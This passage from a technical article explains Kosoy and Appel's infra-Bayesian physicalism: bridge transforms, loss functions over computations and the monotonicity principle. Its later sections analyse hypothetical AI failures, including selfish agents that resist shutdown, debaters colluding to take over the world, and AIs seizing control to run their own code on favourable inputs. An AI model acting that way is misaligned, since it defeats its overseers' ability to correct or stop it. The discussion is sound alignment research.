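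Kosoy also described the problem to Filan as a failure of agreement. The robot and its engineers see the same evidence from different places, and only the robot concludes that it is in a simulation. Robert Aumann proved that people with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. But Cartesian agents do not share a prior, because each one's hypotheses describe the world from its own position. Kosoy conjectures, but has not proved, that a version of Aumann's theorem holds for physicalist agents in the same universe, which would rule out this kind of manipulation.

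Kosoy and Appel say that hypotheses without bridge rules "should allow for a superior learning rate", though so far this is only an expectation. Shorter hypotheses improve the bounds they cite for Cartesian agents, but those bounds don't cover the bridge transform. If a robot has to search for runs of G, the extra computing time may also cancel out the benefit of the saved bits.

### What nobody has proved

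The accounting above assumes a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses, which Kosoy and Appel do not define. Kosoy told Filan that one would not be hard to construct. One could take Solomonoff's construction and give each program access to an oracle whose answers are subject to Knightian uncertainty.

She later sketched a more specific version, in which a program directly determines which computational universes belong to α. The program can query two oracles, one that answers according to the actual outputs y and one according to some alternative y′. It may exclude y′ from α only if the oracles have given it different answers about some program. Suppose y and y′ differ only in a digit of pi. If a universe never queries that digit, it must leave y′ in α, and so it does not run that computation. This is a reasonable way to assign a complexity penalty to physics without a bridge rule, but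 several such constructions are possible, and a difference of a few dozen bits between them could reverse the 10-bit lead in the example.

It is also unknown how much computation the transform requires. The definition requires testing every map from Γ to Γ. With three programs that print one bit each, Γ has 8 members and there are 8^8 maps, about 17 million. With ten programs there are 2^10,240. A good algorithm would not test the maps one at a time, but Kosoy and Appel leave the complexity of the transform as an open question. Kosoy told Filan that the difficulty of the calculation for infra-Bayesian agents in general depends entirely on the prior, as it does for ordinary agents. With a limited form of Solomonoff's prior, the calculation is possible but takes an extremely large amount of computation, and in some simple environments it seems to be about as hard as the ordinary version.

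No one has proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent, or even found the right definition of regret for one. About a year after the article appeared, Kosoy wrote that she had made little progress on its open problems and had found no new faults in it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls the missing connection to learning theory "the biggest hole in the theory" now that the monotonicity requirement has been removed.

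Recent progress has been on the infra-Bayesian foundations. In May 2026, the newest entries on Kosoy's list of posts were two papers on learning theory from April and June 2025. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) belong to this line of work. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of its choice. In the robust version, each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to an option, and the agent must learn which hypothesis is true.

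The 2026 paper measures regret against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis is only that an option wins between 40 and 70 percent of the time. An agent that wins 40 percent of the time has done as well as the hypothesis guarantees, even if the option could have won more often. This is an easier standard than matching whichever hypothesis looks best in hindsight. Results of this kind are probably necessary for a physicalist theory of learning, but a bandit agent is given the results of its choices, so it never has to locate itself in the world.

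### Learning mathematics instead of physics

Kosoy has since proposed a different account of what a physicalist agent should learn. An agent cannot safely learn all of physics by experiment because some experiments are traps. If the robot tests whether a footbridge will hold by driving onto it, it may not survive. Computations usually have no traps, and with enough time the agent can run any that eventually stop. Kosoy therefore proposes that the agent learn facts about computable mathematics and use them to plan according to a fixed prior about the physical universe.

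Her design has three parts. The Simulator is a general-purpose computer for thought experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans. The Learner decides which computations the Simulator should run and studies the results. After a training phase of τ steps, the Learner writes a program for the Controller, which runs it in the world through the sensors and motors. The robot would simulate many crossings of the footbridge before the Controller moved its wheels.

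Kosoy then defines success by comparing the agent with the best available policy at each length of training. In simplified notation, her condition is

Σ loss(τ) ≤ Σ [best(τ) + exist(τ) · ε(Θ, N)],

where the sums run over all training lengths τ below N. Here best(τ) is the lowest loss that any policy could achieve at that length, given how the agent behaves at shorter ones, and exist(τ) is the highest probability that the universe runs a copy of the agent that has followed its policy so far. The allowance ε must shrink to zero as N grows. If ε is 0.01 and exist(τ) is always 0.5, the agent's average loss may exceed the best by at most 0.005. The allowance is smaller when the agent is unlikely to exist, which keeps the agent from meeting the condition merely because most universes don't contain it.

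The Learner must be able to choose its experiments at random. If it followed a fixed rule, the worst case would include mathematics that behaves well on the cases the Learner tests and badly everywhere else. The condition also leaves out the side effects of the Simulator's computations, including any harm to beings that it simulates, because an agent that worried about these effects could not experiment freely. Kosoy thinks the danger is limited, since nothing in the training phase has access to observations from outside, but she does not claim to have ruled it out.

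This account suits the problem of finding G, because whether a given physics program runs G is a mathematical fact that the agent could learn by computing. Kosoy states the condition but doesn't prove that a particular algorithm meets it. Even an algorithm that met it would only approximate the best plan under the agent's initial prior. If that prior gave the simulators' universe 2^240 times the weight of ours, more training would make the robot better at obeying the simulators.

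## How can an agent that values computations care about gliders, diamonds or people?

A Cartesian agent's loss depends only on its own actions and observations. Kosoy told Filan that this is a defect in itself. She cares about a suffering person whether or not she can see them, and a paperclip maximizer wants paperclips even when it isn't looking at them. A loss that depends only on camera pictures can't express either preference. The page *ontology identification* similarly notes that AIXI can be made to show its webcam lots of pictures of diamonds, but that this is different from getting it to make diamonds.

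Although people and paperclips are physical things, it is hard to define the loss on physical states instead, because each physicalist hypothesis has its own set of states, Φ. A loss defined on arrangements of particles has no value for the states of a hypothesis about fields. *Ontology identification* gives the example of programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. Their AI represents a carbon atom as a basic element of its model, and they write a utility function that refers to that element. If the AI later learns that atoms contain smaller particles, its best model may no longer have any such element, and the utility function would then refer to nothing in the model. Kosoy and Appel call this the ontological crisis problem.

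### Translating physics into paperclips

One possible solution is to define values over a fixed set of states Φ₀, where each state might specify the number, positions and colors of all paperclips. Each hypothesis would then come with a map ν from its own set of states Φ to Φ₀. Kosoy and Appel reject this because ν is itself a bridge rule. It has to translate a description of quantum fields into one of paperclips, which is the same kind of task as translating it into one of pixels.

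The simulators can therefore exploit ν as they exploited the camera rule. Suppose our universe takes 400 bits to describe and its ν takes 250. The simulators' universe takes 410 bits, and they record the state of our paperclips there in something like electron spins, where it can be read with a 50-bit ν. Their hypothesis takes 460 bits and ours takes 650, so the agent becomes almost certain that the paperclips it cares about are patterns of spins that the simulators control.

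The problem of the towel over the camera also returns, because a hypothesis that contains ν can refer to paperclips in very few bits. It can then add an exception with a short description, such as Kosoy and Appel's example that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red.

This argument assumes that each hypothesis needs its own ν. If a single procedure could find paperclips in any physical theory, no hypothesis would need its own ν, and the simulators would gain nothing from an easily read record. Nobody has such a procedure for paperclips, but the bridge transform is meant to be one for computations, so Kosoy and Appel define value in terms of computations.

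### One domain for every hypothesis

A physicalist agent's loss L(y, α) depends on the outputs of programs, y, and the manifest facts, α. It doesn't depend on Φ, which the agent discards before evaluating the loss. This choice is based on a philosophical view called computationalism. In the version that *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes, whether something exists depends only on whether the universe runs a particular computation, anywhere and in any way.

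Two agents with different bodies can have the same loss function, as long as they use the same list of programs. A person has eyes and a robot has a camera, so a loss defined on the person's observations would be undefined on the robot's. A loss on pairs (y, α) at least makes clear what it would mean for the two to have the same goal. Kosoy and Appel consider this an advantage for AI alignment, where the aim is often to give a machine its user's values.

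Two agents can have different values even if their loss functions have the same domain. A loss function can refer to the agent's own source code, G, and a selfish one has to. Two robots with different code that each care about their own happiness therefore have different loss functions, but they can have the same one if they both care about Alice's happiness.

### The selfish agent

Definition 3.1 turns an ordinary Cartesian loss L, defined on complete destinies, into a loss on pairs (y, α):

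L_phys(y, α) = min over experienced histories h of [max over destinies d that begin with h of L(d)].

An experienced history is one in which physics fixes all of the agent's actions. Suppose the agent acts, sees red or green, and acts again, and that the destinies beginning with action 0 have losses of 0.1 for 0r1, 0.4 for 0r0, 0.5 for 0g0 and 0.9 for 0g1.

| Actions that physics fixes | Experienced histories, with the worst loss that could follow | L_phys |
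|---|---|---|
| G(empty) = 0 | "0" (0.9) | 0.9 |
| G(empty) = 0, G(0g) = 0 | "0" (0.9), "0g0" (0.5) | 0.5 |
| G(empty) = 0, G(0g) = 0, G(0r) = 1 | "0" (0.9), "0g0" (0.5), "0r1" (0.1) | 0.1 |

The maximum uses the worst possible continuation for the part of a life that the universe has not run. The minimum then selects the copy that is best off. Extending an experienced history leaves fewer destinies open, so the maximum cannot rise. In each row, the loss therefore comes from a history that no other experienced history extends.

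Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary. In a discussion under the article, Kosoy explained that a sum over programs would also have worked, and that they chose the minimum because it seemed less extreme. The agent may have any loss that obeys the monotonicity principle: the loss must never rise when more computational facts become manifest.

### Things the agent never observes

Suppose a robot's task is to keep a cat fed in a room the robot can't see into. At each step the robot either fills the bowl or doesn't, and the cat either eats or doesn't. Definition 3.2 models this with a set of states (here "fed" and "hungry"), a program T that computes the next state, and a rule E that gives the observation for each state. Here E gives the same observation, a closed door, for both states. The cat's choice is one of "nature's actions", the inputs to T that the robot doesn't control.

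A history now lists the robot's actions, nature's actions, the observations and the states. It is admissible if it meets three conditions:

1. The robot's actions and observations form an experienced history.
2. Each observation is the one that E gives for the state at that step.
3. Each state after the first is the output of T for the previous state and the two actions that followed it, in every member of α.

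The loss has the same form as before, with admissible histories in place of experienced ones. The universe must now run T as well as the robot. If it runs the robot but nothing that depends on T, the longest admissible histories contain only the first state, and the maximum is the loss when the cat goes hungry from then on.

Kosoy and Appel note that T is part of the definition of the state, not a claim about physical reality. The laws of physics have no term for a fed cat, so the agent has to work out whether the quantum fields in the next room run the program that defines being fed, whatever laws those fields follow.

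In another version, T doesn't take the robot's action as an input. The robot can then influence the cat only because T's outputs depend on what G does, as a mathematical fact about the two programs.

### A glider in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its neighbors are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Suppose an agent's loss is 0 if there is at least one glider at step 4 and 1 if there is none. A glider counts only if it sits in a 5 × 5 square whose other cells are all dead.

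The relevant programs are T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, where T_t takes a square of cells and computes the middle cell's state t steps later. Since a cell can affect only its neighbors in one step, T₁ needs a 3 × 3 square and T₄ needs a 9 × 9 square. The agent's list has a separate program for each input pattern, so T₁ alone contributes 2⁹ = 512 programs.

Definition 3.3 considers pairs (C, h), where C is a finite region of the grid's history and h states which cells in it are alive. Such a pair is admissible if it meets two conditions:

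1. If C contains a cell at some step, it also contains every cell at every earlier step that could have affected it.
2. For every cell in C and every earlier step, the appropriate program T_t, applied to the earlier cells, outputs the state that h gives. This must hold in every member of α.

For a glider at step 4, the smallest possible region is a stack of squares that shrink towards the top.

| Step | Square | Cells | Outputs that physics must fix |
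|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 × 13 | 169 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 × 11 | 121 | 121 |
| 2 | 9 × 9 | 81 | 162 |
| 3 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 147 |
| 4 | 5 × 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | | 445 | 530 |

Each cell at step 4 accounts for four outputs because the second condition applies from steps 0, 1, 2 and 3. Many of the 530 outputs are the same, since every all-dead square of a given size is the same input.

Without the first condition, C could consist of only the 25 cells at step 4. There would be no earlier cells to apply T to, so the glider would count as existing in any universe, even an empty one. The first condition requires C to include the past of its cells, so C must go back to step 0. The cells at step 0 have no past, so physics doesn't have to compute them, and any starting pattern is admissible. A loss that counted gliders at step 0 would therefore be 0 in every universe.

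The loss is

L_c(y, α) = min over admissible (C, h) of [max over histories g that agree with h on C of L(g)].

Suppose a computer simulates a lone glider but stops after step 3, and nothing else in the universe fixes the outputs for step 4. The largest useful region then ends at step 3. The rules guarantee a glider at step 4, but the maximum covers every way of filling in the remaining cells, including ways that break the rules. In some of these the glider vanishes, so the loss is 1. If the computer runs one more step, the region can include the finished glider. Every history that agrees with this region contains a glider, so the maximum is 0. The minimum over regions is therefore also 0, whatever else the universe runs. The result is the same if a person carries out the steps by moving stones on a board according to the same rules.

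The second condition covers jumps of every length because single steps would not be enough. An agent that knows the rules knows all 512 outputs of T₁, and the bridge transform treats a known output as realized, as it did for the unplugged lamp when the agent knew the digit of pi. If only single steps mattered, every history that follows the rules would be admissible in every universe. The agent can't know every output of T₄, which has 2⁸¹ possible inputs. But an agent that has already worked out how a lone glider moves would still find a glider in every universe. So a practical loss would have to concern patterns whose future the agent can't easily predict.

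Kosoy and Appel introduce the definition by asking what happens if an agent maximizes the number of gliders, but the definition as written doesn't seem to support that goal. The programs take a patch of cells as input but not its position, so two distant gliders need the same outputs as one. Once a universe has run one glider, a region made of a thousand distant copies of the stack above is also admissible. The minimum will select that region or something larger, so the agent gets credit for any number of gliders after running one.

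A program that computes the whole board at once would probably solve this, because a board with two gliders would be a different input from a board with one. This would fit Kosoy's view that exact copies count only once, except when they are parts of the same, more complex computation.

### Diamonds

*Ontology identification* uses diamonds as a test case because they seem easy to define. One can measure the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* simplifies the task further by giving the agent unlimited computing power, placing it outside its universe, and removing any predictors. The main remaining difficulty is linking the word "diamond" to a model of the world that nobody has seen in advance.

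To specify a diamond maximizer, Kosoy and Appel first choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. The theory could be classical physics, with diamond defined by properties such as hardness, or nonrelativistic quantum mechanics, with diamond defined by its molecular structure. The two definitions may pick out the same things in our universe but different things in others. They compare this with Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet where the liquid that looks and behaves like water has a different chemical composition. They think no single theory is the right choice, because the choice only determines what "diamond" means.

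The chosen theory then takes the role of the Game of Life. It has states and a program that computes how they change. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the universe runs that program from the corresponding starting state. When the agent discovers nuclear physics, it changes its Φ but not its loss. It then has to work out whether a universe of protons and neutrons still runs the atomic theory's program.

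That may not have a clear answer, because the old theory is only approximately true. In a real diamond, an atom of carbon-14 eventually decays into nitrogen, and a theory with permanent atoms doesn't allow for this. Kosoy and Appel propose to treat a theory as incomplete, leaving part of what happens to nature, like the cat's choice to eat. A theory that leaves more to nature will fit more universes but place fewer limits on what counts as a diamond. A reader of their article asked what evidence there is that rough models of physics can be turned into loss functions in this way. Kosoy and Appel sketch the method but don't work through an example.

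They leave theories that involve chance as an open problem. A program has one output for each input, but these theories give only probabilities for the next state. One could treat each chance event as another of nature's actions, but then the probabilities would not affect which histories are real. Any definition of diamond that relies on the random outcomes of quantum measurements would face this problem.

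A physicalist diamond maximizer would be satisfied with a detailed simulation of diamonds, but not with pictures of them, because displaying a picture doesn't run the program for carbon atoms. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist paperclip maximizer wants the universe to run a simulation of physics that contains many paperclips, and that for such an agent there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. The agent might even prefer a simulation, since a simulation can start with a diamond the size of a planet. It would therefore not meet the needs of someone who wanted diamonds for drill bits.

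### People

Kosoy and Appel think human preferences are not very different from a diamond maximizer's. They imagine a loss function based on a "theory of people" implicit in the human brain, since most of what people value involves other people and their relationships. In the interview, Kosoy gave examples of increasing scope. A selfish agent could want the universe to run the agent's own code with a nice bath and tasty food as input. A kinder agent could want this for programs that represent other people. It could also treat a whole society, including the interactions between its members, as one computation and have preferences about how that computation goes.

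Filan suggested a preference that such a loss can't express. Someone might want chairs if the world runs on classical physics and sofas if it runs on quantum physics. He compared a quantum universe containing a simulation of a classical world with a classical universe containing a simulation of a quantum world. Both universes run both computations, so the agent can't prefer one to the other. Kosoy agreed that this was about right and said people could find it objectionable or liberating. She asked whether her love of trees and happy people should depend on whether the universe is made of strings or quarks.

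Her question is a good reason to ignore the deepest level of physics, since few people would love their children less after a discovery about strings. But people who prefer a living friend to a simulated one usually care about something less remote than that, such as being able to meet the friend. A loss function can express part of this by requiring the two people to interact within the same computation, but it can't express the further wish that their shared world not be a simulation. People with that wish value something other than a computation, and under physicalism they would have to be treated as mistaken or their wish left out.

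The agent also has to get its theory of people from somewhere. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a sentence, and physicists can supply a theory for diamonds, but nobody has written down the theory of people we have in our heads. An error in it could be serious. If it defined a person as having a soul that makes choices independently of the brain, and no physical universe ran such a program, no policy could reduce the loss and the agent would have no reason to help anyone. In discussing alignment, Kosoy and Appel simply assume that an AI "somehow learns" its user's loss function. The bridge transform offers an answer to the problem of finding people in an unknown physics, but it doesn't help with the problem that takes its place, which is writing a program whose running amounts to a person's life.

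### Why the agent still needs physical states

If neither the loss nor the choice of policy refers to Φ, why do hypotheses include it? A reader told Kosoy that he didn't see how Φ was supposed to solve the ontology identification problem, or why the agent couldn't have a prior over Γ alone.

Kosoy replied that Φ was never meant to solve that problem. Infra-Bayesian physicalism's solution is the claim that computational universes and sets of them, the y and α of the loss function, are the correct ontology. The constructions for cats, gliders and diamonds translate other ontologies into this one. A prior over Γ alone would not be enough, because the loss and the fair counterfactual depend on α. For example, T has the same outputs in a universe that feeds the cat as in a universe with no cat, but the universes differ in whether physics fixes those outputs.

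A prior directly over pairs (y, α) is still possible. Kosoy starts with Φ because the choice of prior matters. The laws of physics are short when they describe fields or particles, but a list of all the computations that those fields run might have no short description of its own. She thinks the right prior is arguably the one obtained by applying the bridge transform to a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses.

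While answering, Kosoy also saw a possible way to remove Φ. Because the bridge transform is idempotent, the agent might get much the same result from a simplicity prior over beliefs about y and α, restricted to beliefs that the transform leaves unchanged. Stating this restriction would still require the transform. She did not claim that the two priors are equal, and she added that the ultimate prior for general intelligence is a large open problem and that solving it may require Φ.

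## Why must running more computations never make things worse?

Under the monotonicity principle, the loss never rises when more computational facts become manifest. An agent that wants diamonds or fed cats can satisfy this principle, but an agent that wants less suffering has difficulty doing so. The principle follows from two parts of Kosoy and Appel's theory, not from a view about what is valuable. The bridge transform never rules out that the universe runs a program, and the agent judges every policy by its worst case. If the agent dislikes a program, the worst case is that the universe runs it, and nothing the agent does can exclude that.

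### A program the agent dislikes

Suppose an agent doesn't want the universe to run the program that prints the trillionth digit of pi. The agent's loss is 5 if the universe runs the program and 3 if it doesn't. (Losses usually range from 0 to 1, but the scale doesn't matter here.) The agent can leave the lamp plugged in, so that it shows the program's output, or unplug it.

If the lamp shows the output, the universe certainly runs the program, and the agent expects a loss of 5. If the lamp is unplugged and the agent doesn't know the digit, α can be {0, 1}, with a loss of 3, or {0}, with a loss of 5, so the worst case is still 5. The agent gains nothing by unplugging the lamp, and wouldn't unplug it if that took any effort.

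An agent that likes the program does have a reason to act. The table gives its expected losses, including those for the noisy lamp, where the probability that the universe doesn't run the program can be as high as 0.5.

| Agent | Loss if run | Loss if not run | Lamp shows output | Noisy lamp | Unplugged lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the program | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Dislikes the program | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
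| Doesn't care | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last two agents evaluate every lamp in the same way, so nobody could tell them apart by watching what they choose.

Proposition 3.1 extends this to every loss function. Let f be a loss on a finite set whose members are partly ordered, and define

f_max(x) = the maximum of f(y) over all y ≤ x.

This new loss never decreases as x moves up the order. The proposition states that if an ultracontribution Θ is downward closed, then Θ(f) = Θ(f_max). For the bridge transform, moving up the order means moving to a larger α, where fewer facts are manifest. The nearest monotone version of a loss L is therefore

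L_max(y, α) = the maximum of L(y, α′) over all α′ ⊆ α that contain y.

For the disliked program, L_max(0, {0, 1}) is the larger of 3 and 5.

Since f_max is never smaller than f, Θ(f_max) is at least Θ(f). Now suppose we take the contribution in Θ with the highest expected f_max, and move its weight on each point x to the point at or below x where f is highest. The result is still in Θ by downward closure, and its expected f equals the original contribution's expected f_max. So Θ(f) is also at least Θ(f_max), which proves the proposition.

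The proposition concerns the agent's beliefs before it removes the possibilities that contradict a policy, but the agent evaluates the policy only after removing them. The argument still works after this step for a program whose output is unconnected to G's, because the agent can suppose that the universe runs such a program without changing which of its own histories are real. Kosoy and Appel conclude that one might as well require a monotone loss from the start.

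### Red rooms and green rooms

A reader asked Kosoy whether the principle sets a baseline, to which the agent's particular values are then added. She answered that it is only an inequality and gave an example. A selfish agent without memory can have just two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The universe may run the agent's code on both of these inputs, on one of them or on neither. The principle requires

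- L(neither) ≥ L(red only)
- L(neither) ≥ L(green only)
- L(red only) ≥ L(both)
- L(green only) ≥ L(both)

The agent may rank red and green in either order, but it must rank "neither" worst and "both" best, with ties allowed.

Suppose the green room is a torture chamber, and the agent would rather not exist than wake up there. The middle column of the next table lists losses that express this preference, and the last column lists the losses the agent in effect acts on.

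| Inputs on which the universe runs the agent | Intended loss | Nearest monotone loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Green only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent still prefers the red room to the green one. But it no longer prefers nonexistence to torture, and if one copy is already in the red room, it no longer minds a second copy waking up in the green one.

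Kosoy inferred from this requirement that the total destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating an additional world with no causal connection to ours can never be bad overall. She also inferred that, for a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of the agent never do harm. These statements ignore that the loss also depends on the programs' outputs, but Kosoy didn't think this changed the conclusions much.

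Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss has the same consequence, because it treats the unlived part of a life as the worst possible continuation. A robot will therefore never prefer to die, even if its future is painful. They note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

The principle compares running a computation with not running it, so an agent can still rank two different computations in either order. The robot that looks after a cat can prefer a fed cat to a hungry one, but it can't prefer no cat to a hungry one. Similarly, an agent whose loss depends on the whole history of a society can prefer a history without torture to one with it, because these are different computations. It can't prefer an empty universe to either history, or object when someone adds a separate universe full of torture.

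Most people would object to that. A person may decide that a life of unrelieved agony is worse than no life. Kosoy and Appel grant that such preferences seem coherent and that humans arguably have them, since people can imagine worlds they would call net negative. When a reader asked how the theory could then model humans, Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know. About a year after the article appeared, she called this the strongest objection to the formalism and said every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. Her research overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) calls the principle "a bizarre constraint on values".

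### Four responses

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, beginning with the one they found most plausible.

**People are not perfect physicalists.** Our ancestors didn't need to be physicalists to survive, and people took many centuries to stop regarding human minds as metaphysically special. If only a perfect physicalist has to obey the principle, human preferences don't refute it. Kosoy and Appel suggest the theory may then need an account of Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe. For example, such an agent might add a "theory of epiphenomena" to each hypothesis to predict which of several copies it will experience being.

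This would help the agent with the red and green rooms. If a hypothesis specifies which room "I" will wake up in, the agent can fear the green room even though a copy of it is safe in the red one. But the extra theory is a rule for picking out an observer, and its length would again lower the hypothesis's prior probability. The response also fits some human preferences better than others. A person who objects to the torture of strangers in a distant universe isn't wondering which of them she will be, so her objection doesn't seem to come from a belief that her own mind is special.

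**Something is wrong with the formalism.** Kosoy and Appel mention an easy way to avoid monotonicity by keeping only the maximal points of the bridge transform and their mixtures. In effect, the agent assumes that the universe runs no more computations than it has to. With the unplugged lamp, the agent would keep α = {0, 1} and drop α = {0}. Its loss from the disliked program would be 3, compared with 5 for the lamp that shows the output, so it would have a reason to pull the plug.

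They object that this change spoils the transform's behavior when an agent refines a hypothesis, and they expect it to damage learning somehow. The lamp example shows how it could. Suppose the agent has unplugged the lamp and then works out the digit of pi. The changed transform treats a known output as one that physics fixes, so the agent's loss rises from 3 to 5. It rises in the same way if the digit turns out to be 1. The agent can foresee this, so it would accept almost 2 units of extra loss to avoid the calculation. With the original transform, narrowing a hypothesis never raises the worst-case loss. The change therefore has a serious defect, but other ways of removing the requirement may not share it, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later presented new definitions that remove the requirement.

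**An agent can't be sure that death is the end.** It has never died before, so it has no experience of what follows. Unless its prior is dogmatic, it gives some probability to an afterlife, so death is better in expectation than the worst possible outcome. Suppose a painful life has a loss of 0.95 and final death has a loss of 1. If the agent sees a 10 percent chance that death leads to an afterlife with a loss of 0.2, its expected loss from dying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and it prefers to die. If it sees a 5 percent chance, its expected loss from dying is 0.96, and it prefers to live.

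On this view, someone who seems to prefer death to agony merely has a prior biased against believing in death. This poorly describes people who are confident that death is final and prefer it for that reason. Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning applies to agents that aren't selfish, for whom the destruction of everything might not be final either. But if someone adds a separate world of torture, nobody dies and nothing is destroyed, so uncertainty about an afterlife can't explain why people would object.

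**The principle is right and people should accept it.** One reader of the article offered some support for this, with an argument they called handwavy. Evolution gave our ancestors a strong drive to avoid intense suffering because the situations that caused it usually threatened their chances of reproducing. A preference for nonexistence could be a side effect of that drive that an idealized evolution with unlimited computing power would not have produced.

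Even if the evolutionary story is true, it doesn't settle whether someone should keep the preference it explains. Evolution also gave people their fear of death, which agrees with the principle, and the same reasoning would make that fear equally suspect. Accepting the principle would mean regarding the creation of a separate world of pure misery as neutral at worst, and the mathematics provides no independent reason to do so.

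Kosoy and Appel still thought monotone agents were worth studying. The work might lead to a natural extension of the theory that does without the principle. If not, it would at least clarify what such an extension has to achieve.

### Does the problem start with infra-Bayesianism?

David Matolcsi, who has criticized Kosoy's research program, argues that the principle isn't specific to physicalism. He derives it from infra-Bayesian decision-making and the assumption that the badness of torturing n perfect clones in exactly the same way grows more slowly than n. The badness might stop growing after the first clone, or grow with the square root or the logarithm of n. Matolcsi finds this assumption plausible for much the same reason that Kosoy gave Filan for ignoring the number of copies.

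He also relies on the agent's pessimism about whatever it hasn't observed. The agent has never looked inside a quark, so for all it knows, quarks contain vast numbers of tiny copies of every possible kind of suffering.

Now suppose someone offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years. In the worst case, the quarks already contain an enormous number of copies of this person, suffering in exactly the way the agent plans. If there are 10^12 copies and badness grows with the square root of their number, one more victim adds about 0.0000005 to the total, whereas torturing a single person in an otherwise empty universe would add 1. With more copies, the figure is even smaller. Ice cream is good, so in the worst case the quarks contain none. The child's ice cream therefore counts in full, and the agent accepts the deal.

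A Bayesian with the same values might also think that a big universe contains many tortures and many ice creams. But he would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than the ice cream, so he would still refuse. Matolcsi therefore blames the asymmetry of worst-case reasoning. An agent could avoid the problem by counting every clone in full, because one more victim would then add the same amount of harm however many there already were. Infra-Bayesian physicalism can't do this without major changes, because it depends on a strong form of the assumption that extra copies count for less, in which exact copies of an experience count only once.

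Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows that anything might be simulated somewhere. She makes this assumption in her physicalism because it leads to hypotheses that behave naturally when the agent describes the world in more detail. She conjectures that this behavior matters for learning, but nobody knows whether it is necessary. She also pointed to other ways to explain or avoid the principle, including an agent that treats its human user as a privileged observer.

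Her reply limits the argument's scope, because an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent can refuse the deal. It will do so if it gives enough weight to a hypothesis under which quarks have no inner parts, or under which nothing inside them amounts to a person. A physicalist agent can have the same hypothesis, but the bridge transform will still leave open that the universe runs the victim's program somewhere. So the argument applies in full to the 2021 theory, at least when the loss treats the victim's life as a computation of its own. If the loss instead concerned a single history containing both the victim and the child, the agent could refuse, because a history with the torture would be a different computation from one without it.

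A reader of Matolcsi's argument suggested that, instead of assuming the worst, the agent should assign a value of zero to a thoroughly randomized environment and assume that unknown influences push outcomes towards zero from either side. Random changes make most things worse, which is a good reason for caution in ordinary life, but they can improve something that is already worse than random. For example, random guessing scores 20 percent on average on a test with five choices per question, which is better than choosing wrong answers on purpose. Under this proposal, the agent would have no reason to expect quarks full of torture. But it would lose the guarantee that worst-case reasoning provides, since it could lose more than it had planned for. The reader didn't know how the change would affect the existing proofs.

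### Would a monotone AI be dangerous?

Kosoy and Appel consider what would happen if an AI learned its user's loss function and then acted on the monotone version of it. In their toy model, the user's values are a loss on the history of a cellular automaton, like the loss for gliders. They argue that in all probable scenarios the result would be close to optimal from the user's point of view.

The AI could go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and a future worse than that, because it would choose the future. Kosoy and Appel answer that if those are the only options left, something has already gone terribly wrong. The AI could also go wrong by creating several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, since only the best would count. They see little incentive for it to do this, except as a compromise between users. Suppose it gives two users, Alice and Bob, a world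 each. Alice's world happens to include atrocities against copies of Bob and has a loss of 1 by Bob's standards, while his own world has a loss of 0.1. The AI scores the arrangement as 0.1 for Bob, who would probably consider it worse than that. Kosoy and Appel add that they may have missed other failures.

Another argument for expecting little harm is that suffering uses resources that could have produced happiness, so a monotone AI would rarely create it. Matolcsi strongly opposes relying on this argument. It is weakest when suffering is a by-product of something useful. For example, an AI might be able to plan slightly faster by simulating people in pain and discarding the results. If its monotone loss counted each simulation as a separate world, it would have no reason to avoid these simulations, even if avoiding them caused only a tiny delay.

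Monotonicity causes a different problem for safety proposals that set AIs against each other. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and each can win only if the other loses, so their losses must add up to a fixed total. If more facts become manifest, neither loss can rise. Because the total is fixed, neither can fall either, so both stay the same and neither debater can care which computations the universe runs. Kosoy concludes that physicalist agents can't have strictly opposed goals. She expects two such debaters to cooperate instead, by taking over the world and then running each debater's code with input indicating that it won.

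Kosoy describes similar failures that come from valuing computations, whether or not the loss is monotone. Engineers might try to discourage dangerous long-term plans by making an AI care much less about later rewards. A physicalist agent would then care mostly about runs of its code on short inputs, and would value a run in the distant future as much as one today. Its best plan may therefore be to take over the world and then run its code on pleasant short inputs. An AI trained to forecast events or imitate a person could also take over and run itself on inputs that show it making perfect predictions.

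In 2021 Kosoy and Appel thought that the problems with monotonicity might be milder for imitation-based methods, because these don't need to learn the user's loss function. Kosoy now considers such methods much less safe when combined with physicalism. If so, using physicalism to protect an AI from the simulators described earlier would be counterproductive for most safety proposals, unless the AI also learns what its user values.

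### Kosoy's own proposal

Kosoy's PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, is an attempt at a design that does learn the user's values. She later developed it under the name Physicalist Superimitation and then renamed it Computational Superimitation. The AI is supposed to infer the user's goals from the user's actions, then pursue those goals more effectively than the user could.

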